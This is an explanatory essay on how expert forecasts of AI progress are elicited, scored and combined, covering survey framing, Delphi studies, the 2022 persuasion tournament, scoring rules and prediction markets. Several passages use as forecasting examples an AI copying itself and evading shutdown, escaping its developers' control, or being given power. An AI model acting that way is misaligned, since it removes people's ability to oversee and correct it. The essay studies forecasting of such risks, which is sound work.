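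Suppose one group is asked for the year by which a milestone has a 50 percent chance of being reached, and answers 2045. A similar group, asked for the chance by 2045, might say 35 percent. Neither group is obviously mistaken, and we can't tell from the answers which format comes closer to what people believe. The survey team therefore gives each format to some respondents and averages the results, which here would put the chance by 2045 at 42.5 percent. Averaging stops the choice of format from determining the result unnoticed, but the average still depends on weighting these two formats equally.

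A much larger gap appeared when the Expert Survey changed what machines had to be able to do. In 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that could do every *task*, was 2047. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the date was 69 years later when the question was about every *occupation*, which puts it at 2116.

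If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. One of LEAP's researchers replied to the post that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. A nurse's job may be more than a list of tasks, for example, if patients want a person to do them. But the question was about what machines could do, and 69 years is a large gap to explain this way. More likely, respondents find it harder to imagine machines doing "every occupation" because the phrase makes them think of particular people at work, rather than the list of separate problems they picture for "every task".

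Quoting only one of the dates makes expert opinion look more settled than it is. For example, MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), a sponsored article, gives the 2047 date for "every possible task" but does not mention occupations.

The most extreme effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study of members of the public. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent, or 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

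| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5 percent | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 percent | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the form of the number and the examples beside it. People may treat percentages as a scale from 1 to 99 and rarely think of writing 0.0001. They may also have taken lightning and the presidency as hints about how large an answer the researchers expected. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another, then repeat the comparison with more everyday examples, such as rolling a five with a die.

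Most people probably have no settled number in mind for an event like this and build one from whatever is in front of them, so we can't conclude that the public really believes the smaller figures. Institute staff expected the effect to be weaker for experts and superforecasters, who have usually thought about the subject before and are more used to small probabilities. When asked for percentages, these groups gave 6 percent and 1 percent, respectively, for extinction by 2100. Even a far weaker effect could matter, since a hundredfold one would turn the experts' 6 percent into 0.06 percent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

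The danger is smaller for most AI milestones because their probabilities are well above zero. It is greater when a map includes a rare event, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet and evading every attempt to shut it down.

### Predicting what a panel will think

For some milestones, no test would satisfy everyone, so organisers can instead ask people to predict how a named group will later judge the outcome. Murphy and colleagues did this in LEAP's first survey, with three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

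The institute asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. On average, experts answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one. The institute's report and public announcement presented these figures as probabilities, so experts appeared to see a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

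A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. *A major flaw* compares this to elections, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

A blogger known as titotal worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The expert also expects the panel to be slightly too ready to see it. If progress is rapid, there is a 90 percent chance that the panel will say so, and if it is not, there is still a 20 percent chance. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

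$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 \approx 0.36$$

This expert should answer 36 percent if asked what the panel will say, and 23 percent if asked what will happen.

LEAP's question was about the share of panelists, which adds another complication. Suppose the same expert, who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. The probability-weighted average is again 36 percent, which is the best answer under the institute's squared-error scoring. But an expert who names the most likely result will say 20 percent. The same beliefs can therefore produce an answer of 23, 36 or 20 percent, depending on how the expert reads the question.

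A reader also cannot work backwards from the published average to the probability experts gave to rapid progress. If experts expected the panel to split as in the example, an answer of 23 percent would imply about a 4 percent chance of rapid progress. If they expected 60 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and 5 percent when it was not, the same answer would imply a 33 percent chance. The institute did not collect the figures needed to tell which interpretation is right.

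It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The full text ran to more than three pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute asked for forecasts of a panel's vote on whether progress has been "rapid" because nobody can settle that question objectively. Votes can be counted, so the institute can check the forecasts and pay for accuracy. Its researchers also wanted to separate a panelist's own opinion from the panel's. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict fairly how colleagues will vote.

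These are good reasons to include such a question, but they do not justify reporting the answers as probabilities of the event. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to the announcement. The error did limited damage because it affected one of 18 questions and the report's main findings had other support, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

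The correction did not address the post's original complaint about the scenarios. Even the slow one involves a good deal of progress, and panelists had no option for less, so the list may have nudged them towards expecting more. One of the report's researchers replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Later events have made the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for software. By May 2026 METR had found a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours. But to find out whether the list influenced panelists in 2025, the institute would have needed to give some of them a different set of scenarios.

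Asking two questions would have avoided most of the confusion over the 23 percent. Panelists could first give their own probability of rapid progress, which would go unscored, and then predict the panel's verdict, which the institute could score. If they also predicted how the panel would vote if progress was rapid and if it was not, readers could check whether the answers were consistent.

The institute's AGI question of spring 2026 was clearer. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The answer is at least a probability, though it is still a forecast of opinion.

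The median expert gave 80 percent. The institute then asked what year it would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The heading above these results in the institute's summary omits the condition and gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". Someone with exactly these views would put the chance of a majority agreeing by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and that chance would not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

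## Exchanging reasons online

Two experts who read a question the same way can still give dates 20 years apart. One may know of a result that the other has missed, or they may know the same facts and weigh them differently. Averaging their answers hides the difference, so many elicitations ask people to explain their answers, read each other's explanations and answer again.

### Delphi, round by round

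Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi as a forecasting method. In a Delphi study, the organisers might ask nine roboticists for the year by which there is a 50 percent chance that a robot can make coffee in a stranger's house.

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The nine answers are 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2060.
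2. The organisers send everyone a summary without names. It gives the median (2033), the spread and the main reasons, especially those behind the extreme answers. The expert who said 2028 has seen a much better robot hand. The one who said 2060 thinks robots are still hopeless at recovering after they drop something.
3. Everyone answers again. The expert who said 2045 had not heard of the new hand and moves to 2036. The one who said 2028 had not thought about dropped cups and moves to 2030.
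4. The organisers send a new summary, and the cycle repeats until they stop it.

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, often at two or three. Another is to stop when answers barely change between rounds. Stable answers may still be far apart, and that is a legitimate result. Organisers who insist on agreement risk continuing until dissenters give in or leave.

When experts drop out between rounds, it can also look as if the group was persuaded. If the two experts with the latest dates quit after the first round and nobody else changes an answer, the median moves from 2033 to 2031 and the latest date from 2060 to 2040. Organisers can avoid this error by comparing only the answers of people who took part in both rounds.

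Even when the same people answer, the spread may narrow because some moved towards the median just to avoid standing out, rather than because the reasons persuaded them. To test this, the organisers could show half the panel only the numbers and the other half the numbers with the reasons.

Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague or defending a position they have taken in public. But it also hides the writer's expertise, which helps readers judge a comment. For example, a remark that robot hands are about to improve is more credible if the writer builds them. Organisers can restore some of this information by labelling each comment with the writer's field, though in a small panel the label may reveal who the writer is.

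The delay between rounds gives people time to look things up and prevents the first confident speaker from setting the direction of the discussion. However, it also slows the process, and busy people drop out. The organisers have a lot of influence, since participants usually see only the organisers' summary of what others wrote.

Real-time Delphi removes the rounds. Participants log in, answer, and immediately see the group's current median and reasons. They can return and revise their answers until the organisers close the exercise. A question that would take months by email may take a couple of weeks, and an expert can respond to an objection while the person who raised it is still engaged.

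The drawback is that people no longer see the same information. The first to log in see almost nothing, while those who arrive late see a median that a few early answers may have shaped. Good software therefore hides the summary until a person has answered, and saves that first answer so organisers can see how much people later changed their answers. A forecasting platform with a running group forecast and a comment thread works much the same way, except that people post under account names.

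### A Delphi on how to forecast AI

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used Delphi in *Forecasting AI Progress* to decide which research questions researchers in the field should tackle first. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 answered an open email questionnaire about which questions and methods researchers should prioritise and what they were neglecting.

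Four facilitators merged the answers into a list and put it in a shared online document, where participants could comment anonymously. In the second round, 12 of the 15 participants rated 38 questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can researchers best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
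| How can forecasts inform decision-makers and lead to suitable action? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| How can researchers identify the most plausible paths to various transformative AI technologies? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting of AI be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |

The fourth question is close to the one the Knoxville workshop tried to answer, and the panel thought it important but hard. The last question got the lowest feasibility score of all 38. Among methods, the panel rated combinations of statistics and judgment most important, at 4.52. Delphi got 3.69, ahead of prediction markets (3.18) and forecasting tournaments (2.99), even though five of the 15 first-round respondents had worked on developing forecasting platforms.

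The exact ranking deserves little weight. Participants could skip items, and only eight rated the importance of the top-ranked question. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.74, so the average has a standard error of about 0.26 points, larger than the 0.14-point gap between first and third place. The facilitators also accidentally left out the question at the top of their list, "What are the most important forecasting targets?", when copying it, so nobody rated that question.

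Some scores may reflect how the suggestions were worded. The panel ranked a broader discipline for measuring AI progress joint last for importance, at 3.00. Yet it gave 4.20 to combining measures so that people can compare AI with humans, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard as much the same issue. The facilitators paraphrased most of the suggestions in as few words as possible, and they acknowledge that this lost nuances.

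The discussion stage could have cleared up such confusion, but it drew only two minor comments. The facilitators had made it optional because they feared people would drop out. The study also had no second round in which participants saw the group's ratings and rated again, so it can't show whether exchanging reasons would have brought their views closer together. The study still produced a broad list of questions without requiring participants to meet.

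Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn that the pool of suitable experts is small and that badly run studies could tire them out. They advise newcomers to practise on doctoral students, for example by running a Delphi on questions already posted on Metaculus and comparing the results.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more intensive exchange, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described how teams would write explanations to persuade others to change their views in the right direction. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or general long-run risks.

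Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published:

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions and revised again.
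4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than 5 million words, or about 30,000 each. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions about years after 2030, the institute also rewarded people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. This gave participants a reason to understand opposing views even if they did not accept them.

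The two groups stayed far apart on AI. The table gives median forecasts from the tournament and from a smaller follow-up in 2023. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, while the follow-up's "existential catastrophe" also included a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Exercise and outcome by 2100 | Group | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
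| Tournament: extinction caused by AI | AI experts | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| | Superforecasters | 0.5 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Follow-up: existential catastrophe caused by AI | Concerned group | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| | Sceptical group | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent |

How much the tournament's groups converged depends on the measure. The gap between their forecasts fell by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the experts' forecast only went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times, which closes a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Both groups' forecasts fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' original position.

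Karger said in the interview that the experts may have changed their forecasts because they were persuaded, but also because they saw news during the tournament that people were paying more attention to AI safety. Separating the two effects would require a similar group that forecast over the same months without any discussions.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Some explanations concern the format. Karger pointed out that participants met only on an online platform, had no set hours for discussion and had nobody to help them find the source of a disagreement. In one typical exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion went no further.

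Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the effort over too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned to them. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, quotes his account at length.

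McCluskey did make progress with one person, who thought it was a mystery how AI could ever understand causality. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causes, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. That objection was specific enough to answer, but many superforecasters had a vaguer suspicion that recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look closely enough. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. A participant on the other side made the same complaint about the people worried about AI.

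More evidence about AI did not quickly settle the matter either. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most kept their views. The suspicion of hype now looks mistaken. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

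Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. People who weighed evidence impartially should have changed their forecasts after four months of argument, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views may not, especially about the distant future, where they run little risk of embarrassment. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

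The second finding fits the explanation well. The first also has a benign explanation, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100. Karger made a similar point in the interview, saying that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

The 2023 follow-up was a better test of whether the format was to blame. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the forecasts had hardly changed. Three of the six concerned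 participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

This makes misunderstanding a less likely cause of the deadlock. But the institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had helped find the concerned group. People with less settled views might have changed them more.

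The institute also asked whether the two sides expected different things in the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by an average of only 1.2.

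The groups disagreed more about what would follow from powerful AI, and how fast. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction or another severe decline in human population or wellbeing within the next thousand years.

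This disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. A few months of discussion is unlikely to overturn such assumptions, but it can reveal them. For anyone mapping the paths of AI, the 405-year difference is more useful than an average of the two dates because it identifies a step that the two groups see very differently.

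Participants also said that they would learn a great deal from seeing whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute's preferred explanation is that if someone whose reasoning they trust changed their mind, that would suggest important new information had appeared. If so, another drawback of anonymous exchange is that, although it protects people from pressure to conform, it keeps them from seeing that a colleague they respect has changed position.

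The two groups disagreed about risk but sometimes agreed about what to do. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked people how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Karger suggests that future exercises might find more agreement by asking about policies directly.

### Wikis and argument maps

A wiki is a slower way to exchange reasons, because people improve a shared text over months or years instead of answering by a deadline. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed a wiki that would have linked each design for human-level AI to its components. If several rival designs needed the same kind of memory, for example, the links would show that progress on memory mattered to all of them.

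Such a project depends on people writing for it, and getting them to do so can be hard. The 15 participants in the 2020 Delphi had already volunteered their time, yet their shared document got only two comments. The tournament's participants, who had deadlines, teammates and prizes, wrote millions of words. An expert who spends a day on a wiki page helps everyone else but gets little credit, while a paper counts towards a career. Early contributors also have almost no readers, because few people visit a half-empty wiki.

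Wikipedia overcomes this because it has so many readers that only a tiny fraction need to edit. A specialist wiki has far fewer potential contributors. If 2,000 people in the world could write competently about architectures for human-level AI and 1 percent of them did so, the wiki would depend on 20 people, probably the keenest supporters of particular designs.

Wikipedia is also a poor model for elicitation because its rules require editors to summarise published sources and forbid original research, whereas elicitation is meant to collect judgments that experts have not published. And a wiki page normally shows one current text, so an expert who disagrees must overwrite someone else's view or add a paragraph of objections, and readers can't easily tell how many people hold each position.

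Argument maps, such as those on the debating website Kialo, keep the positions separate. Each map starts from a claim and places the arguments for and against it underneath, and each argument can have its own supporting arguments and objections. The arrows show which statements support or undermine others, whereas the arrows on a causal map show which milestones help to bring others about.

The tournament produced something close to such a map. Each team wrote a shared summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar's post combined these summaries under six headings. The table gives four of these headings. "Misaligned" here means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

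| Point in dispute | Reasons for more concern | Reasons for less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Will sufficiently advanced AI arrive in time? | Recent progress has been faster than predicted | Larger models may stop bringing the expected gains, and past forecasts of advanced AI have a poor record |
| Could it cause a catastrophe or extinction? | It could use many means, including biological weapons, and might need to succeed only once | Millions of people live in remote places, and killing them would be costly and bring AI little benefit |
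| Would it be misaligned? | Safety research is progressing more slowly than AI development | The safety field is growing, and AI may help with the work |
| Would people give it power? | Handing over critical systems would be very efficient | People would see the danger and regulate it |

Paid participants wrote the raw material and a small team of editors arranged it, so the method does not depend on volunteers as the wiki does. However, the list does not show how much each argument mattered. A superforecaster who gives a probability of 0.1 percent and an expert who gives 10 percent could both accept every argument on the list and differ only in how much weight they give each one. An organiser could measure this by asking people for a probability before and after they read each branch. The organiser could also vary the order of the branches, since the first argument people read may move them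 more than the fourth.

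## Scoring forecasts and combining them

After panellists have exchanged reasons and revised their answers, the organiser still has many different forecasts for each milestone. Knowing whose earlier forecasts were good helps the organiser combine the new ones into a single forecast.

### Calibration and scores

If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance should happen. Checking this takes many questions, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of 20 unrelated milestones could plausibly see anywhere from 10 to 18 of them happen. AI milestones are also rarely unrelated, since one surprise about the pace of progress can make a forecaster wrong about ten benchmarks at once.

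Good forecasters need calibration, but they also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If AI reaches 30 percent of the milestones on a list by their deadlines, someone who answers "30 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which milestones to expect.

The simplest scoring rule is squared error. If someone gives an event probability $q$, the score is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, and lower is better. As *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) notes, tournaments generally use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared error and so runs from 0 to 2. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

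| Forecast | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For squared error, a line of algebra shows why. If someone believes the probability is $p$ and states $q$, the expected score is

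$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when $q = p$. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.25 for reporting 90 percent. A rule that measured the absolute distance from the outcome would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect an error of 0.42 for answering honestly and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

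Squared-error and log scores differ most on rare events. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control after one forecaster gave this a 1 percent chance and another gave it 0.1 percent. Their squared errors are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score is therefore better at separating people who forecast rare disasters, though anyone who said 0 percent gets minus infinity if the event happens.

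In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) measured calibration and discrimination separately on 136 questions from the last season of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, had named the top 2 percent of each season's forecasters superforecasters. Polls of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.18, against 0.25 for polls of everyone else. Calibration error was tiny in both groups (0.009 and 0.008), so nearly all of the advantage came from discrimination.

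A proper scoring rule can stop being proper because of how an organiser applies it. If only first place wins a prize, people have a reason to exaggerate, because a bold forecast that happens to come true outscores sensible ones. Another problem affects questions of the form "will this happen by a given date?", which include most questions about AI milestones. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that averaging daily scores over the time such a question is open rewards people for overstating the probability.

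Suppose a question asks whether any model will pass a test within two months, and the chance is 20 percent in each month if none has passed yet. The honest forecast at the start is 36 percent. If a model passes in the first month, the question closes and the opening forecast makes up the whole score. If none does, the forecaster makes a second forecast and the opening one counts for only half. Because the opening forecast counts for more when the answer is an early yes, the forecaster gets the best expected score by opening at about 47 percent. The organiser can fix this by always averaging over the full two months and counting any time after the question closes as a perfect score.

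### When the answer is decades away

Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060, when it will be too late for the score to help decide whom to listen to. A reward that distant also gives people little reason to work hard on their answers.

The usual substitute for scoring long-range forecasts is to score the same forecasters on questions that settle within a year or two, as LEAP does. But someone may predict next year's benchmark scores well by extending a trend, while a forecast for 2060 depends mostly on whether the trend will last.

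Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. Forecasters who think the others are competent and trying to get the answer right should expect the others' answer to be close to their own best guess at the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method for the distant questions in its 2022 tournament. *Research Summary: Prediction Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two tests. In one, groups answered questions with checkable answers under either ordinary or reciprocal scoring, and researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

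In the other test, participants predicted how many people would have died of COVID-19 if various policies, or combinations of them, had taken effect immediately. Of the 19 who filled in a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by 15 percent on average. Some thought the other group would be biased in a particular direction, and some thought they had information that the others lacked.

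Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's forecast, has two weaknesses that matter for AI. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model may believe that a milestone has a 60 percent chance but expect the panel to say 25 percent. The engineer then scores best by answering 25, so the engineer's knowledge is left out of the forecast. Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. On one hard programming benchmark, a model reached LEAP's median forecast years early, but someone who had guessed that median would still have scored well.

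### Five forecasts into one

Suppose five experts put the chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2030 at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. Reasonable rules for combining these numbers give answers that differ by a factor of two.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31 percent | Rival views, when nobody can tell which is right |
| Median | 20 percent | Panels where some people may have misread the question |
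| Geometric mean of odds | 25 percent | Careful forecasters weighing evidence |
| The same odds raised to the power 1.5 | 16 percent | Forecasters who each know different things |

The mean makes sense if the organiser thinks one of the five forecasters has the right view of AI but has no idea which one. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of reaching the milestone is 31 percent. The person who said 80 percent accounts for 16 of those 31 points.

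The median limits the damage from mistakes, but it also limits the influence of well-reasoned extreme forecasts. If the median is 20 percent and someone whose forecast was already higher changes it to 99, the median stays at 20 percent, whether the 99 is a typo or has an excellent reason behind it.

The third rule works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, correspond to 20 percent. The organiser multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

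$$\left(\frac{5}{95} \times \frac{10}{90} \times \frac{20}{80} \times \frac{40}{60} \times \frac{80}{20}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.33$$

Converting back gives 0.33/1.33, or about 25 percent. This rule handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a research result should double everyone's odds. The combined forecast is then 40 percent whether the experts update before the organiser combines their forecasts or the organiser combines them first and then doubles the odds. With the mean, updating first gives 41 percent and combining first gives 47 percent.

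However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near 0 or 100 percent. If the lowest forecast were 0.01 percent instead of 5, the mean would fall by only one point, to 30 percent, while the geometric mean would drop from 25 percent to 9. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. This matters for questions about catastrophe, where people give tiny probabilities they may not have thought about carefully.

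Extremizing means raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50 percent. There is a good argument for this when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, and each finds a clue that makes an event four times as likely as not, so each says 80 percent. If they found the same clue, 80 percent is the right combined forecast, and the right power is 1. If they found independent clues, the odds should be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Any kind of average will then be too cautious, and the right power is 2. Real panels usually fall somewhere between these two cases.

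Random error is another reason. *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* explains that someone whose considered view is 90 percent has more room to err downwards than upwards, so noise tends to lower high forecasts and raise low ones.

An organiser has little basis for choosing the power without a record of settled questions from a similar panel. Atanasov and colleagues fitted theirs to earlier seasons and got 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. *Aggregating forecasts*, a post on LessWrong, cites an analysis in which the best power was between 1.161 and 3.921. For the five experts, the low end gives a combined forecast of 22 percent and the high end gives 1 percent.

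Extremizing does harm when the panelists have already shared their information, because it then counts the same evidence twice, and when they are already overconfident. It also uses 50 percent as the starting point, which can push a forecast the wrong way. Suppose AI has reached about 10 percent of similar milestones on time in the past. A combined forecast of 25 percent then means that the experts have found reasons for optimism. Extremizing from 50 percent lowers the forecast to 16 percent, while the same power applied from 10 percent raises it to 36 percent. Nobody knows the right starting point for most AI milestones, so it is safer to publish the plain combined forecast next to any extremized one.

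If one forecaster is much better than the rest, weighting by past accuracy changes the combined forecast more than the choice of average does. In the Good Judgment Project's formula for ordinary teams, the most accurate person counted about 16 times as much as the median one. If the expert who said 10 percent gets that weight and the others each get a weight of 1, the mean falls from 31 percent to 15 percent. If the expert who said 80 percent gets it instead, the mean rises to 68 percent.

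The Project's algorithms combined such weights with extremizing and a preference for recent forecasts. According to *Research Summary: Prediction Polling*, the algorithms improved accuracy by 35 percent over an unweighted average. Pavel Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a record of about 20 questions was enough for useful weights. But those questions were about geopolitics, and weights based on them would have favoured superforecasters over AI experts in 2022. The superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress by more than the experts did, so weights for AI milestones should come from AI questions where possible.

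### How a prediction market sets a price

A prediction market combines opinions through trading rather than an averaging formula. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent will pay $50 for such a contract, and buying it pushes the price up. The price therefore serves as the group's probability.

The traditional design for a betting market is a continuous double auction, in which each buyer needs a seller. If few people care about a question, someone with good information may find nobody to trade with. To fix this, the economist Robin Hanson proposed the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a computer program always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains that the method combines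 a scoring rule for individuals with a betting market for groups. Hanson also designed it to handle bets on linked events.

The program keeps count of the "yes" shares ($q_Y$) and "no" shares ($q_N$) that people hold. For shares that pay $100, the cost formula is

$$C = 100\,b \ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

A trader pays the difference between $C$ after the trade and $C$ before it. The organiser chooses $b$, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price. The price of a "yes" share is

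$$100 \times \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

Atanasov and colleagues used play money and set $b$ at 250. A new market starts with no shares and a price of $50. A trader who buys 100 "yes" shares raises the price to $59.87 and pays 25,000 × (ln(e^0.4 + 1) − ln 2), or about $5,497, just under $55 a share. The shares pay $10,000 if the event happens, for a gain of $4,503, and nothing if it doesn't, for a loss of $5,497. A trader who believes the chance is 70 percent expects to gain about $1,500.

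These amounts come from the logarithmic score. Moving the forecast from 50 to 59.87 percent improves its log score by 0.180 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.220 if it doesn't. Multiplying by 25,000 gives the trader's gain and loss. The market in effect pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, and with only one trader it amounts to scoring that trader's forecast.

The organiser covers the difference. In this example the program can lose at most 25,000 × ln 2, or about $17,300, however many people trade. *LMSR Implementation Notes* (2010) warns that losing the maximum is the usual outcome, so organisers should treat it as the price of the information. *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (Berg and Proebsting, 2009) explains how to handle rounding so that traders can't exploit it.

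The automatic trader seems to help. In one season of the tournament, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to one of the two kinds of market. Over 147 questions, the markets with the automatic trader were more accurate than the auctions, especially on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

### Markets against polls

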